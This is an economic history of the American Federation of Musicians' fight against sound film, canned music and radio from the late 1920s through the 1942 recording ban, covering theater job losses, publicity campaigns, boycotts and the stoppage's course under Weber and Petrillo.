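# How organized labor fought the automation of creative work, and what it won

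## The musicians, their union and the machines that replaced them

In the late 1920s sound film, followed by records and radio, allowed one recorded performance to replace thousands of live ones. Professional instrumentalists lost the most, and in the United States and Canada nearly all of them belonged to one union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). Over the next three decades the AFM tried to slow the replacement, stop it, collect money from it and make employers hire musicians anyway. Unions of performers, writers and printers later used similar tactics against synthesizers, computer typesetting and, from 2023, generative AI. The AFM's options depended a good deal on the kind of union it was.

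### A union of casual workers

Delegates from 26 local musicians' unions, which had 4,000 members in total, founded the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) in 1896. By 1928 it had 146,421 members, according to the economist Leiter's history of the union, *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953). Each city or regional branch was a numbered Local, such as Local 802 in New York or Local 10 in Chicago. The Locals dealt with the theaters, hotels and dance halls in their own territory. The national office set terms for traveling bands and, later, for film and recording work.

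The national office also had authority over the Locals, so a few men could commit the whole profession to a fight. Every local contract was subject to present and future national rules, which let the national union call a Local out on strike before the Local's contract expired. From 1919 the bylaws let the president set aside any union rule, except those on finances, whenever he judged that there was an emergency.

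Most musicians had no lasting employer. Someone who wanted a band hired a contractor, who knew which players were free and put a group together for the evening or the season. Players bid against one another for work, and contractors cut wages to win jobs. Many union members earned their living mainly from other work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in the November 1931 issue of its Monthly Labor Review that 305 of the 748 Washington Local members living in the city had other occupations. Sixty-four of them worked for the government and 48 were clerks.

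The union held this scattered workforce together through the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members. It tried to bring players in rather than keep them out, because musicians learned to play without its help and anyone a Local turned away became a competitor. In New York the entrance examination was a formality. Once players joined, the AFM disciplined them through an "unfair list" of employers. A member who worked for anyone on the list risked expulsion, which normally ended a career. A theater that hired one nonunion violinist could lose everyone else in the pit. By 1905, in Leiter's judgment, the AFM controlled its trade more completely than any other union in the American Federation of Labor, the national body it belonged to.

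Employers kept the right to choose and dismiss individual players. The union cared about wages and, very often, about how many players were hired. A theater took in about the same money with twelve players in the pit as with fifteen, so an owner free to choose the number would hire twelve.

Most musicians' work was casual, but theater pits offered the steadiest and most desirable jobs in music, and film had created most of them. Before the movies, theaters employed only a few thousand players. Exhibitors at first tried showing pictures without music, but the absence of the theater's "wonted glamour" was too noticeable, according to the union's journal, International Musician (1931). Silent film then multiplied theater employment by ten, and by 1926 the pits employed 22,000 musicians.

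Leiter puts these players at nearly a fifth of the AFM's membership, although the share is closer to 15 percent of the 1928 total. They had more influence in the union than their numbers alone would have given them, because they solidly supported the leadership and because a strike in the pit spoiled the show while films were silent. By 1931 the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, was admitting that musicians could no longer close a single theater by refusing to work.

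### Sound film, records and radio

Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronized a phonograph disc with the projector, in New York in August 1926. Interlude's *How 1926 Technologies Launched Classical Music Into the Modern Age* recounts that the New York Philharmonic recorded the score for *Don Juan*, the first feature to use the system. Fox followed in 1927 with Movietone, which put the sound on the film strip itself. Talking actors got most of the attention, but a recorded score could replace the pit orchestra even in a film without dialogue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the August 1931 issue of the Monthly Labor Review, traced the loss of musicians' jobs chiefly to these scores.

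Phonograph records did musicians little harm for a long time. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and companies had been recording orchestras since 1913. Leiter thinks that records at first created more work for musicians than they eliminated, because they led a large public to want music. That changed when radio stations began to fill their airtime with records. In the early 1920s musicians had played on the air unpaid, for the publicity. Once the Locals set wage scales for broadcasting, stations found that records were a cheap substitute, and they commonly let listeners believe that a band was in the studio.

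From about 1930, stations could also use transcriptions, recordings made for broadcast rather than for sale to the public. They sounded nearly as good as a live program, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*. Larger stations hired orchestras, while those in smaller towns relied on recordings and network programs.

For a few years radio seemed likely to rescue musicians' livelihoods, but it supported few of them. The Monthly Labor Review found that one Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in all of 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. Yet Weber estimated in 1931 that only 500 to 600 players nationwide, excluding featured stars, made a living from broadcasting. By 1937 well over half of all stations employed no musicians. On a smaller scale, jukeboxes replaced the two- and three-piece bands of small-town cafés. Leiter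 guesses that this eliminated hundreds of jobs. The union scornfully called all of this "canned music," and it never found a way to control jukeboxes.

### What an orchestra cost, and what the equipment cost

Leiter compared the cost of a theater's musicians with the cost of sound equipment. Fifteen players at an average of $60 a week cost $46,800 a year. Sound equipment cost $13,500 to $15,000 for a theater of 2,500 to 3,500 seats, and $9,000 for one of 750 to 1,250. A large theater that dismissed fifteen players saved $900 a week, so the equipment paid for itself in 15 to 17 weeks.

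Leiter left out the conductor's salary, which makes the orchestra look cheaper than it was. He also left out the cost of running the sound system, and the saving could begin only when the musicians' contract expired or the owner bought it out. The weakest part of the example is its assumption of fifteen musicians. Theaters that showed only films were by far the most common kind, and they had typically employed one to seven musicians, according to the Monthly Labor Review. Variety (1928) reported that the Loew chain's New York theaters that dropped all their musicians in 1928 had orchestras of five to seven. With six musicians at $60 a week each, the owner would save $360 a week and pay off a $9,000 system in 25 weeks, which is still a very good investment.

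Neighborhood theaters in Washington saved too little on musicians to recover the cost of sound equipment quickly. The city's eleven first-class neighborhood houses, which averaged about 1,000 seats, had only 15 regular musicians in total before sound, and they let 14 go. At $60 a week per musician, that saved each theater an average of about $76 a week. But projection now required two licensed operators, where one operator and a low-paid assistant had often been enough, and wages in the booth also rose. Based on staffing and pay figures in the Monthly Labor Review, the projection payroll at these houses rose by about $62 a week per theater. At the remaining $14 a week, a theater would have needed more than twelve years to cover a $9,000 machine.

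So the wage saving explains the switch to sound only at the large theaters. Owners of small theaters must have installed it because audiences wanted sound pictures, so an organist's offer to play for half pay would not have changed the outcome. National attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to *Music History* (2010) in *Allegro*, Local 802's magazine. Some of Washington's smaller theaters closed because they could not afford the equipment.

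### How fast the jobs went

The best evidence on employment comes from the union's own accounts. The AFM took 2 percent of working members' earnings for a defense fund, and its treasurer reported how many theater musicians had paid.

| Period | Musicians employed in theaters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | Leiter |
| 1928–29 | 19,780 | AFM tax, in Monthly Labor Review |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | AFM tax, in Monthly Labor Review |
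| 1930–31 | 9,795 | AFM tax, in Monthly Labor Review |
| 1934 | 4,100 | Leiter |
| 1950 | 4,085 | Leiter |

The number of movie musicians' jobs fell from 22,000 to 4,100 over eight years, a drop of 81 percent. In 1928–29, more than two years after the Vitaphone's debut, nine-tenths of the jobs were still there. Half of those then disappeared in the worst two years. This decline was slower than in the common account, in which all 22,000 jobs disappeared within two years. It was also slower than in Allegro, which says more carefully that most movie musicians lost their work in that time. The tax figures may run a little late, since a player who lost a job in midyear had presumably already paid something, but a lag of a few months is too short to explain the difference.

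Part of the delay was physical, because theaters had to install sound equipment. Only 1,300 had it at the start of 1929; two years later, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 did. *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen, 2020) finds that the transition to sound also took several years for actors and ended many of their careers, including those of minor players.

Union contracts delayed layoffs. A Washington movie theater first installed sound in December 1927, and every movie theater in the city had converted by the middle of 1930. Yet the musicians in the white theaters lost their jobs all at once in October 1930, when a new agreement between the Local and the theater owners took effect. In the theaters that converted first, the old agreement had kept musicians on the payroll for almost three years after sound equipment made them unnecessary.

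The Great Depression began while theaters were replacing their musicians, and it caused some of the job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose Washington for its November study because it believed the slump had affected that city less than any other of its size. Even so, the Monthly Labor Review counted 108 musicians displaced from the white theaters, 60 percent of the total. In the theaters for Black audiences, 21 of 23 lost their jobs. Sound alone could therefore produce losses at least as heavy as the national figure of about half. Theaters also weren't short of money when the big cuts began. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, reports that a Fox executive said in July 1929 that business was running 30 percent above the year before, and it describes the industry as prosperous through the first years of the Depression.

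After 1930 the two causes are much harder to separate. The orchestras that survived the first wave were mostly in theaters that combined films with vaudeville, where live acts still needed live accompaniment. As attendance fell, owners cut the vaudeville to save money and dismissed the musicians too. By August 1931 the Depression had "greatly accelerated" this process, according to the Monthly Labor Review. Much of the drop from 9,795 to 4,100 probably happened this way. But the jobs did not return when the economy recovered, and in 1950 theaters of every kind, including opera and burlesque, employed 4,085 musicians.

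### Who gained

Sound film also created work for musicians in the studios that recorded the scores. There were about 200 of these jobs, roughly one for every 110 musicians who had played in the pits in 1926. They paid $500 a week and went to exceptionally skilled players. Hundreds of unemployed musicians traveled to Los Angeles hoping to get one. Most went home, some on borrowed money, and Weber let the Los Angeles Local bar newcomers from film work.

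Projectionists did better than musicians. In Washington, 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became licensed operators earning $40 to $85. Representatives of the five big theater chains claimed that sound had added more projectionists nationally than it had removed musicians. There is little support for that claim in the Washington figures, where white theaters had 103 people in their projection booths before sound and 107 after. The new operators were not former pit musicians, and the musicians' and projectionists' unions had no arrangement for moving anyone from one trade to the other.

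The Bureau checked on 101 displaced Washington musicians about a year later. Only 11 had full-time work in music. Another 19 had part-time playing or teaching, 21 had gone into other fields, 20 had left the city and 22 had no job. The Bureau could not find the remaining 8. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in a theater at $10 a week. Another, a widow with two children, had earned $42.50 a week as an organist and took a department store job at $16.

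The union as a whole was badly damaged but survived. Membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then recovered to 134,372 by 1940. At the end of the decade the AFM still had its closed shop, but it had lost its old base in the theaters.

### The musician who makes the machine

James Caesar Petrillo, who ran the Chicago Local and became national president in 1940, took little interest in the claim, made in Weber's publicity in the late 1920s, that mechanical music debased the art. According to Leiter, Petrillo argued as early as 1929 that musicians differed from other workers who lose their jobs to technology because they personally create the device that replaces them. Unlike a weaver, who does not build the power loom, a violinist who plays for a recording is making the product that will put pit musicians out of work. Petrillo held that musicians had a right to protect themselves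 by refusing to make recordings.

Whatever its merits as a claim of right, it concerned recording, where the union still had power. A strike in a theater had become useless, because the theater could run without its orchestra. Companies could also make projectors, phonographs and transmitters without musicians. But these machines were worth little without new recordings, which only living players could make in the 1930s. The AFM represented nearly all the good players. If they all refused to record, they could cut off the supply to every theater, station and jukebox at once.

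Several AFM locals, most prominently St. Louis, wanted to try this in the late 1920s. Weber opposed it, and the conventions of 1928 and 1929 sided with him. He thought no union could block an invention for good. His more troubling objection was practical. The studios needed only a few hundred players, so they could afford to offer them guaranteed annual salaries to leave the union.

The musicians who made recordings and those who lost work to them were mostly different people, though Petrillo spoke of the musician who destroys himself. A studio player on $500 a week was making the recordings that replaced a pit player on $60, and refusing to record meant giving up a very good living for the pit player's sake. In nearly everything the union tried afterward, it struggled with how to hold the two groups together and how to share whatever it won.

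The musicians' union began with persuasion, through a publicity campaign called the Music Defense League and boycotts of theaters. It also used recording bans, quotas and standby pay. In a recording ban, musicians collectively refused to record; the largest ban began in 1942. Quotas set how many musicians a radio station had to hire or how much it had to spend on them. Standby pay went to musicians who did nothing while a machine or someone else performed, a practice that critics called featherbedding. The union eventually won trust funds from the record companies. These funds collected a payment on each record sold and spent the money on live work for musicians in general. Later contracts added reuse payments, owed to the performers themselves when a recording was used again.

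## Publicity campaigns and theater boycotts against sound film, 1927 to 1937

The first fights over sound film were local, and musicians won some of them. According to *Allegro*, the St. Louis Local struck twice in 1927 and got its movie theater musicians seven weeks at full pay, during which they did not play because the films already came with music. *Labor Troubles*, a film-history chapter on the unions and the talkies, seems to put those seven weeks a year earlier.

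In the autumn of 1927 the players at the city's Grand Central theater again demanded pay during sound films, and this time the dispute turned violent. Musicians picketed the Idlewild Theater in East St. Louis, other workers refused to cross the line, and in February 1928 somebody bombed the building. The police blamed labor activists. A month later the Skouras brothers, who ran the Grand Central, agreed to stop laying off whole orchestras, and the Local called off its strike. The Grand Central kept seven musicians on full pay, at $60 a week each, to play for ninety seconds to three minutes at each show. Their combined pay of $420 a week was small compared with what the owners saved on the players they had already dismissed.

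The truce lasted only a few months. By July the Local was picketing again, with loudspeaker trucks, and it held an outdoor concert so that the public could compare "natural music" with mechanical music. The next contract cut pay by $13 a week and guaranteed five players per theater for one year. When that year ended, owners did not want orchestras with sound pictures, as The Film Daily's *Musician Situation at St. Louis Near Climax* (1929) reported. The Local settled in December 1929 for a few face-saving concessions.

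Other Locals tried to copy St. Louis in 1928. Players in Des Moines and Omaha struck for $90 a week on sound programs instead of the usual $60. A Seattle manager who had offered to hire eight musicians closed his theater rather than hire fifteen, and someone dynamited three of his theaters. In Chicago, 700 musicians picketed during a three-day strike. None of this stopped the layoffs. Much of the detail comes from Film Daily, whose readers were theater owners, so the record may overemphasize the violence and the stiff demands.

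In August 1928 Weber, the AFM's president, said that sound film had eliminated only about 350 jobs nationwide. By then the union had renegotiated half of its 300 theater contracts, mostly at the old pay but with smaller orchestras. By the end of the year as many as 2,600 theater musicians were looking for work.

### Why a walkout no longer closed a theater

Theater strikes had been unusually powerful before sound equipment made it possible for theaters to stay open during them. Weber (1931) pointed out in *President Weber's Annual Report* that a factory can make up lost output after a strike, while a theater that closes for an evening never recovers the lost revenue.

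Theater chains let the musicians keep some bargaining power for a while. A company that still needed players in some of its theaters would agree to employ a few in the others, as Weber told delegates in International Musician's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930). This is probably why the Skourases gave in in early 1928, when most films were still silent. But Locals that accepted such a compromise without striking did just as well as those that struck first. Once a chain had wired its theaters for sound, it could run all of them without musicians for as long as a strike lasted.

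Projectionists could still stop a show by walking out. During the Chicago strike, Variety (1928) reported that the projectionists' and stagehands' unions morally supported the musicians but were unlikely to walk out unless the owners hired nonunion players. That promise would have been valuable a few years earlier, but in 1928 the owners did not need to hire any players. Communists in some of the larger Locals proposed merging the AFM with the other entertainment unions, but AFM leaders dismissed the idea as a plan to disrupt the union. A merged union might have been able to close theaters wired for sound, but only by persuading projectionists to strike against equipment that had raised their own pay.

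Owners also had time to prepare. Harvard Business Reports (1930) describes a chain whose executives wanted a plan in case musicians went on strike at a 3,000-seat theater in San Francisco, although the musicians there had not threatened to.

### Weber's case for persuasion

That left the recording studios, where the industry still needed musicians. At the AFM's 1928 convention in Louisville, some delegates proposed forbidding members to play in any recording laboratory, "this being the only means to combat this existing evil." The convention rejected the resolution overwhelmingly. Delegates rejected it again a year later in Denver, when, according to Time, about 2,000 theaters had sound. Instead, they told the union's board to continue Weber's propaganda against canned music and "spare no expense."

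Weber had reason to fear that the studios would buy the best players out of the union. About 200 studio jobs at $500 a week came to $100,000 a week, while the theater pits had cost about $1 million a week when the union first counted. So the film companies, which controlled most of the important theaters, could have guaranteed every studio player a full year's salary for about a tenth of the old pit payroll.

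The studio players had little reason to refuse such an offer. An official of the Los Angeles Local predicted that talking pictures would "prove a boon to musicians." Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* quotes a 1929 newspaper report that the city's players were earning concert artists' wages for the first time. The AFM limited them to nine hours of studio work a week. In Pessimists Archive's view, the union feared that newly rich members would no longer see a need for it, but a wish to spread the work would explain the limit equally well.

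Weber also thought that a walkout by a handful of players would only convince the millions of people who liked sound pictures "that we were fools." He reminded delegates that English weavers had smashed the first machines to no effect, and that the cigar makers' union had nearly collapsed after opposing machinery. He had other reasons, but would give them only in person, for fear of helping the other side.

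His critics drew the opposite conclusion from the small number of studio players. A letter in Variety (1937) argued that about 400 musicians could meet all of Hollywood's needs, and that producers would have got rid of those 400 too if they could. On this view, the union had never used its control over the one group the industry could not replace. Weber would have replied that the studios could cheaply buy off such a small group. Nobody knows whether the players would have stayed loyal in 1928, because the union did not ask them to.

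### The Music Defense League

Weber first planned to campaign on the radio. He negotiated with the National Broadcasting Company for weeks, but the deal fell through, he believed, because radio stations used canned music themselves. He then hired a publicity firm, Street & Finney. The first advertisement appeared on October 21, 1929, with a drawing of a robot playing a harp.

Theater musicians paid for the campaign through the 2 percent defense-fund levy, which cost a player earning $60 a week $1.20. Exhibitors Herald-World's *Charge That Sound Dehumanizes Music Is Answered by Industry* (1929) reports that only members working in theaters paid the levy, and the union's own returns are consistent with this, though some accounts describe it as a tax on all AFM members.

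The advertisements said little about jobs. Weber believed that people were used to hearing workers complain about machines and would ignore another complaint, so he wanted theatergoers to feel cheated themselves. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces several of the cartoons, in which the robot feeds instruments into a meat grinder, courts an unwilling muse and nurses a baby who represents the audience of the future. The union also argued that synchronization was a smoke screen, since theaters could have played amplified phonograph records years before and were now charging people for something they could hear at home for nothing.

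The film industry answered that recording musicians had feelings too, and that sound pictures brought better playing to more people. The union had no good reply to the second argument in smaller cities and towns, where live music often meant a very small band or a lone organist. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul*, a history of the campaign, quotes a Madison, Wisconsin, newspaper that found the robot's music as acceptable as that of most local orchestras.

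From January 1930 the advertisements carried a coupon. Readers who signed and mailed it joined the Music Defense League and registered their opposition to theaters eliminating live musicians. Joining was free, and the union returned the few donations it received. It announced 1,785,229 members within sixty days and eventually received more than three million coupons.

Published figures for the cost of all this range from $425,000 to $1.5 million, mainly because they measure different things.

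| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Newspaper space budgeted at the launch in October 1929, in about 600 papers (617 in the second source) | Exhibitors Herald-World; Black Gate |
| $425,000 | Approximate spending by June 1930, on 798 newspapers, 24 magazines and billboards in 11 cities | International Musician |
| Nearly $1 million | Total cost over two years | Leiter |
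| $1.1 million | Estimated total to the end of 1931 | Black Gate |
| $1.5 million | Money in the defense fund at the end of 1928, before the advertisements began | Allegro |

The $1.5 million figure must be wrong for 1928. A 2 percent levy on a $1 million weekly payroll would have raised about $20,000 a week, or a little over $1 million in a full year, and the union had been collecting it only since about the spring. The total would have reached $1.5 million around the fall of 1929, when the advertising started.

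The levy also raised less each year, because it depended on the jobs it was supposed to protect. It would have raised about $1 million in 1928–29 and $700,000 in 1929–30, based on the payrolls the union reported. Delegates voted unanimously in 1930 to continue the League, according to International Musician (1930). A year later, some wanted to abolish the levy and to end the advertising or cut it sharply. Both proposals failed, as International Musician's *The Chattanooga Convention* (1931) records, but the levy was again the main subject at the next convention.

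### What three million coupons were worth

The coupons were supposed to prove to theater owners that the public wanted orchestras. They were weak proof, partly because of how the union collected them. International Musician's *Millions Want Real Music* (1930) told every member to sign a coupon and sign up at least thirty friends. If all 140,000 members had done so, the union would have had more than four million signatures from members and their friends alone. But some Locals did very little, and Weber printed letters from people who plainly had no connection with the union. Still, no one can tell how many of the three million signers were musicians' friends and relatives.

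Attendance also gave owners a better measure of what the public wanted, and it had nearly doubled since 1926. The League's membership equaled about one-thirtieth of one week's audience in 1930, and members had not promised to stay away from theaters.

A ticket bought the picture and the music together, so a customer who liked the picture but hated the music could not show the owner this at the box office without giving up the picture. One of Weber's own letters shows the difficulty. A man from Halifax, Nova Scotia, had paid $2.50 for a seat at the Capitol in New York because he badly wanted to see George Arliss in *Disraeli*. He was disgusted to find that the overture was a film of an orchestra with canned music, and he wished the campaign every success.

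A few correspondents said they had stayed away from theaters. A Detroit man wrote that his family had gone only once since the orchestras left, and a writer in Calhoun, Alabama, vowed never to give the "theatre trust" another penny. Too few people did this to have a visible effect on attendance.

Leiter nevertheless thinks that the League's main achievement was to slow the loss of theater jobs, but he gives no direct evidence. He also claims that the campaign kept up public interest in live music, citing a New York newspaper reporter who questioned six people, five of whom wanted the orchestras back. The union made a bolder claim in February 1930, announcing that the advertising had already "checked" the spread of canned music.

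The employment figures do not support this. By Weber's own count, theater jobs fell by 28 percent between 1928–29 and 1929–30, the year the campaign began, and kept falling afterward. The Depression may have hidden some benefit, since the later losses might have been larger without the campaign. But the union contracts that kept idle musicians on the payroll explain any delay much better than the campaign does.

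A small effect would still have covered the cost. A musician earning $60 a week made $3,120 a year, so $1 million would pay about 320 musicians for a year. If the advertisements persuaded owners to keep 320 players for an extra year, out of nearly 14,000 then working, theater musicians as a group recovered the money. An effect of that size would be too small to see in the national totals. Black Gate suggests that the union would have done better to give $100 to each of the first 5,000 players who lost their jobs. That benefit would have been certain, but it was less than two weeks' pay.

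Weber defended the campaign at the 1930 convention by saying that even if it created no jobs, it had shown employers that the AFM was still alive. He believed this was one reason few of them had tried to use the unemployed to push down wages. Leiter says that many newspapers printed editorials supporting the union, and he attributes this partly to the amount it spent on advertising with them. Black Gate's survey of the editorials finds few writers who expected the campaign to work.

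The union drew on this goodwill in 1931 for Living Music Day. In each city, a newspaper printed a supplement in which merchants advertised concerts in their stores, and the union Local supplied the bands for free. More than 120 cities took part, as did Johannesburg, South Africa. The musicians got publicity and a few odd jobs at fashion openings and trade shows, but merchants and newspapers probably benefited more, and very few Locals were willing to repeat the event.

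### Local 802's boycott

New York's Local 802 had doubted Weber's plan from the start. When he presented it in March 1929, members preferred to discuss sharing the available work and limiting players to three hours of movies a day. A committee later proposed raising the price of recorded music by 25 percent and collecting royalties on talkies, with the money going to a relief fund for musicians. The Local also raised its initiation fee to $100 and admitted only 20 new members a month, although the AFM's usual policy was to admit every competitor.

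By the summer of 1936 the Local had decided to confront the theaters. Nearly 5,000 musicians, actors and supporters filled the Manhattan Opera House to launch a drive to bring "flesh," meaning live performers, back to movie theaters. The Local called for a boycott of neighborhood theaters that employed no musicians. It picketed across the city, printed 50,000 buttons and gave shopkeepers 10,000 placards for their windows.

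The Local had also changed its argument. In a letter to the New York Times, it denied that it was fighting canned music and said its members had lost their jobs to owners who wanted to "swell profits," not to a machine. This was a sensible retreat from the claim that recorded music was bad, since audiences had by then enjoyed sound films for most of a decade. But the Local was now asking moviegoers for a favor. Few neighborhood theaters probably had musicians by 1936, so for most families honoring the boycott meant giving up the movies. In return they would get an orchestra they had not asked for. One family's absence would not change the result, and if the boycott succeeded, the families who had kept going would enjoy the orchestra too.

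The experience of one theater in the same period showed that live music would come back if it sold tickets. The theater's weekly takings from films alone had fallen below $10,000 by December 1935, according to International Musician's *Trend in Entertainment Is Toward Vaudeville* (1937). The manager, Bob Weitman, then added a well-known band and vaudeville acts at no extra charge, and took in more than $60,000 in the first week. But he was selling famous bands on a stage, which did not help an unemployed violinist who had accompanied silent films from the pit.

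The Local's neighborhood committees appealed to theater managers without success. The picket lines shrank over the winter and grew again in March 1937, while the city's other labor leaders kept silent. The Local then concentrated on RKO, which had turned former vaudeville houses into movie theaters and ran 28 theaters in the city. One morning 200 jobless musicians bought seats at RKO's Palace Theatre and refused to leave after the first show. Time reported that they had brought cigarettes and sandwiches and meant to stay until the company hired two orchestras for its theaters in each of the five boroughs. The sit-in kept RKO from reselling those seats for a day, a disruption that a walkout could no longer cause, but it won no lasting jobs.

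In June the Local took its case to the AFM convention in Louisville. *Convention Breaks All Attendance Records* (Weaver, 1937) reports that it was the largest the union had held, with 510 delegates. Delegates offered 14 proposals to restrict mechanical music, including direct action against the film studios and a ban on recording. The AFM leadership opposed the proposals, and they failed. Leiter writes that the national union supported the theater drives, while Allegro says that Local 802 could not get its support. Both may be right if the AFM approved of the picketing but would not pay for it or call anyone else out on strike. The Local had already spent heavily on strike pay and relief, and its leaders thought that continuing alone would ruin it financially. Its board voted to end the strike on July 8, 1937.

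The same convention told Weber to fight mechanical music in another way. He threatened the radio and record companies with a halt to all recording, which the Chicago Local had already begun in its own city. Unlike a theater boycott, this tactic depended on the loyalty of union members rather than the cooperation of moviegoers.

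## Recording bans: Chicago 1937, the national ban of 1942 to 1944, and 1948

A recording ban put pressure on record companies gradually, because they could keep selling their existing recordings. As the ban continued, those recordings lost value fairly quickly because the public wanted new songs, and the companies could not have stockpiled recordings of songs written after the ban began.

The AFM could enforce a recording ban by expelling any member who broke it. But companies could prepare by stockpiling recordings, and once a ban began they could hire singers, who did not belong to the AFM, or import records from abroad. If the ban covered only one city, they could record elsewhere.

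### Chicago stops recording, 1937

Petrillo tried a ban in Chicago first. He announced in December 1936 that from February 1 members of the Chicago Local could not make records or transcriptions without special permission from its board. He knew the companies might shift the work to other cities. "Someone had to start the move," he said, and he believed all the other Locals would follow, though Leiter names none that did.

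The Chicago ban lasted 18 months and cost the city's musicians a quarter of a million dollars in wages. Much of that money presumably went to AFM members in New York and Los Angeles, who could make the same records. A ban by one Local could therefore hurt its own members without doing much harm to the record companies.

The Chicago ban's main effect was on the union. By the June 1937 convention, some people saw Petrillo as a serious challenger to Weber, who praised the ban. Weber dropped his own threat of a national ban once radio stations agreed to hire more musicians. Those agreements lapsed in 1940, after the Justice Department advised that they were illegal.

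The union also began licensing record companies in late 1938. A licensed company promised to hire only AFM members, and no member could work for a company without a license. The union originally intended the licenses to keep records off the air. A federal court made that impossible in 1940, but the licenses remained useful because the union could stop all recording at once by letting them expire.

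### Petrillo closes the gaps

When Petrillo became national president of the AFM in 1940, two groups of excellent players were still outside the union. Solo instrumentalists belonged to the American Guild of Musical Artists, and the Boston Symphony Orchestra was nonunion. He brought both into the AFM before he took on the record companies. The Boston Symphony could not operate without income from records and radio, and it needed the union's cooperation to earn it.

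On June 25, 1942, with the support of two successive conventions, Petrillo notified the record companies that union members would stop recording on August 1. RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca together had about 90 percent of the market, according to Chung in the history podcast episode *The Day the Music Stopped*.

Petrillo mainly wanted radio stations to hire musicians, and he did not expect record companies to provide much more employment. By Leiter's figures, stations bought only 1 percent of all records, while households bought 80 percent and jukebox operators 19 percent. A ban would therefore hurt record companies and their customers long before it hurt radio. The union still chose the record companies because, unlike the stations, they could not do without musicians.

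The parent companies of RCA Victor and Columbia, the two largest record companies, also controlled the NBC and CBS radio networks. This gave Petrillo an indirect way to put pressure on broadcasters, but the parent companies were also rich enough to support their record companies through a long stoppage.

### A stoppage without a demand

Elmer Davis, director of the Office of War Information, asked Petrillo on July 28 to withdraw the notice for the sake of wartime morale. Petrillo refused, and recording stopped on August 1. He still allowed recordings for the armed forces, and Hollywood's studio orchestras kept recording film scores. When a senator asked whether he had banned film recordings too, he replied, "Not yet."

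Petrillo also allowed transcriptions that stations would play once and destroy, but he withdrew this permission on September 3. He later explained that a company could secretly make extra masters or copy the music off a disc, though he admitted none had done so. Leiter instead attributes the withdrawal to the union's lawyers, who thought the exception might be illegal because it favored one kind of recording over others.

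At a Senate hearing on the ban in January 1943, Petrillo acknowledged that he had made no demands before calling the stoppage. Senator Burton Wheeler asked him repeatedly what he wanted and from whom. Petrillo answered, "We want more work," and said that how the recording companies provided it was "up to them." These exchanges appear in NAB's *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), which contains excerpts from the official record selected by the National Association of Broadcasters, the radio industry's trade association and Petrillo's main opponent.

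Petrillo blamed the lack of stated demands on Thurman Arnold, the Justice Department's antitrust chief. He said Arnold treated anything the union put in writing as a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on one business to hurt another. Broadcasters had also told him that renewing their 1937 agreement could send people to prison. Chung offers another explanation. Union leaders had pledged not to strike during the war, and a stoppage with no demands looked less like a strike. Either reason would have made silence legally prudent, but it left the companies with no offer to accept and the public with no clear grievance to sympathize with. In a Gallup poll in late summer 1942, 73 percent of respondents wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12 percent did not.

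His evidence of unemployment was also poor. The union had made no survey before the ban and hurriedly produced one in the three days before he testified. It covered twenty Locals and classed 48,245 members, or 76 percent, as unemployed, against 11,059 with full-time work in music and 3,972 with part-time work. But the union's own president had reported in 1940 that half of all members did not depend entirely on music for a living, so the survey must have counted many people who had other jobs. When senators asked why the rest were not working in defense plants, Petrillo answered that they wanted to be musicians.

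After almost six months, he conceded that the ban had not yet helped the union. "I don't think it is enough of a gain to speak about," he said of the results so far. He could point to a singer known as Singing Sam, whose sponsor had moved him from transcriptions to a live program, and to a few house bands in Chicago that were starting work earlier to play popular tunes not available on records.

The hearing pushed Petrillo toward a demand. Senator Charles Tobey asked whether some licensing or rental plan could give musicians a larger return from their recordings, and Petrillo said yes. In February the union proposed that companies pay a fee on each record and transcription into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. A Local 802 committee had already suggested royalties for a relief fund in 1929. The companies rejected the union's proposal because they did not want to support musicians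 they had never employed.

By then the ban's opponents had lost in court. A federal judge in Chicago had refused in October 1942 to stop the ban under the antitrust laws, ruling that it was part of a labor dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision the following February. The companies could still hope for help from Congress or the wartime labor authorities, and Petrillo told the senators that this hope was why nobody had come to bargain with him.

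### How long the companies could hold out

The record companies had spent the summer of 1942 recording almost without a break. DownBeat (2022), a retrospective in the jazz magazine that had covered the ban, estimates that the new material was enough for only about six months. It included the bandleader Harry James's "I've Heard That Song Before", which he recorded on July 31, the last day before the ban, and which became a huge hit the next spring.

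Record companies filled part of the gap with old recordings. In 1939, Frank Sinatra, then unknown, had recorded "All or Nothing at All" with Harry James's band, and Columbia had sold fewer than 8,000 copies. The company reissued the record under Sinatra's name in 1943 and sold a million. The film *Casablanca* revived "As Time Goes By," but Dooley Wilson, who sang it in the film, could not record it with instruments during the ban, so companies reissued versions from 1931. Reissues could be very profitable, but only companies with large catalogs had many to choose from.

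Singers were a more serious gap in the ban, because a record company could replace the band with a chorus that imitated instruments. According to DownBeat, Decca's president, Jack Kapp, asked Petrillo whether an unaccompanied choir would violate the ban, and Petrillo said it would not. Bing Crosby then recorded "Sunday, Monday or Always" with a choir in July 1943, and it sold well. Other companies rushed out similar records. Petrillo soon changed his mind and warned the leading singers that the union would remember what they had done. They agreed to stop using choral backgrounds. He had no formal authority over them, but they would need AFM musicians again when the ban ended.

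The other ways around the ban produced little. The union did not cover harmonicas and ocarinas, so companies could record them, but few people wanted those records. Some musicians made bootleg records under invented names such as Peter Piper, and other records came in from Mexico and Cuba.

Imports from Britain would have been much more dangerous, but the British musicians' union blocked them. One New York disc jockey, Martin Block, still got British recordings of American tunes from a friend. The AFM called a brief strike at his station, WNEW, and he agreed to stop playing them.

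Wartime shortages gave the companies more time. Shellac, which came only from India, made up about a fifth of each disc, and the government limited how much of it the companies could use. Because they could press fewer records, they had less need for new recordings, so the ban probably hurt them much less in its first year than it would have in peacetime. The pressure on them would increase when shellac became available again.

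### Decca breaks the front

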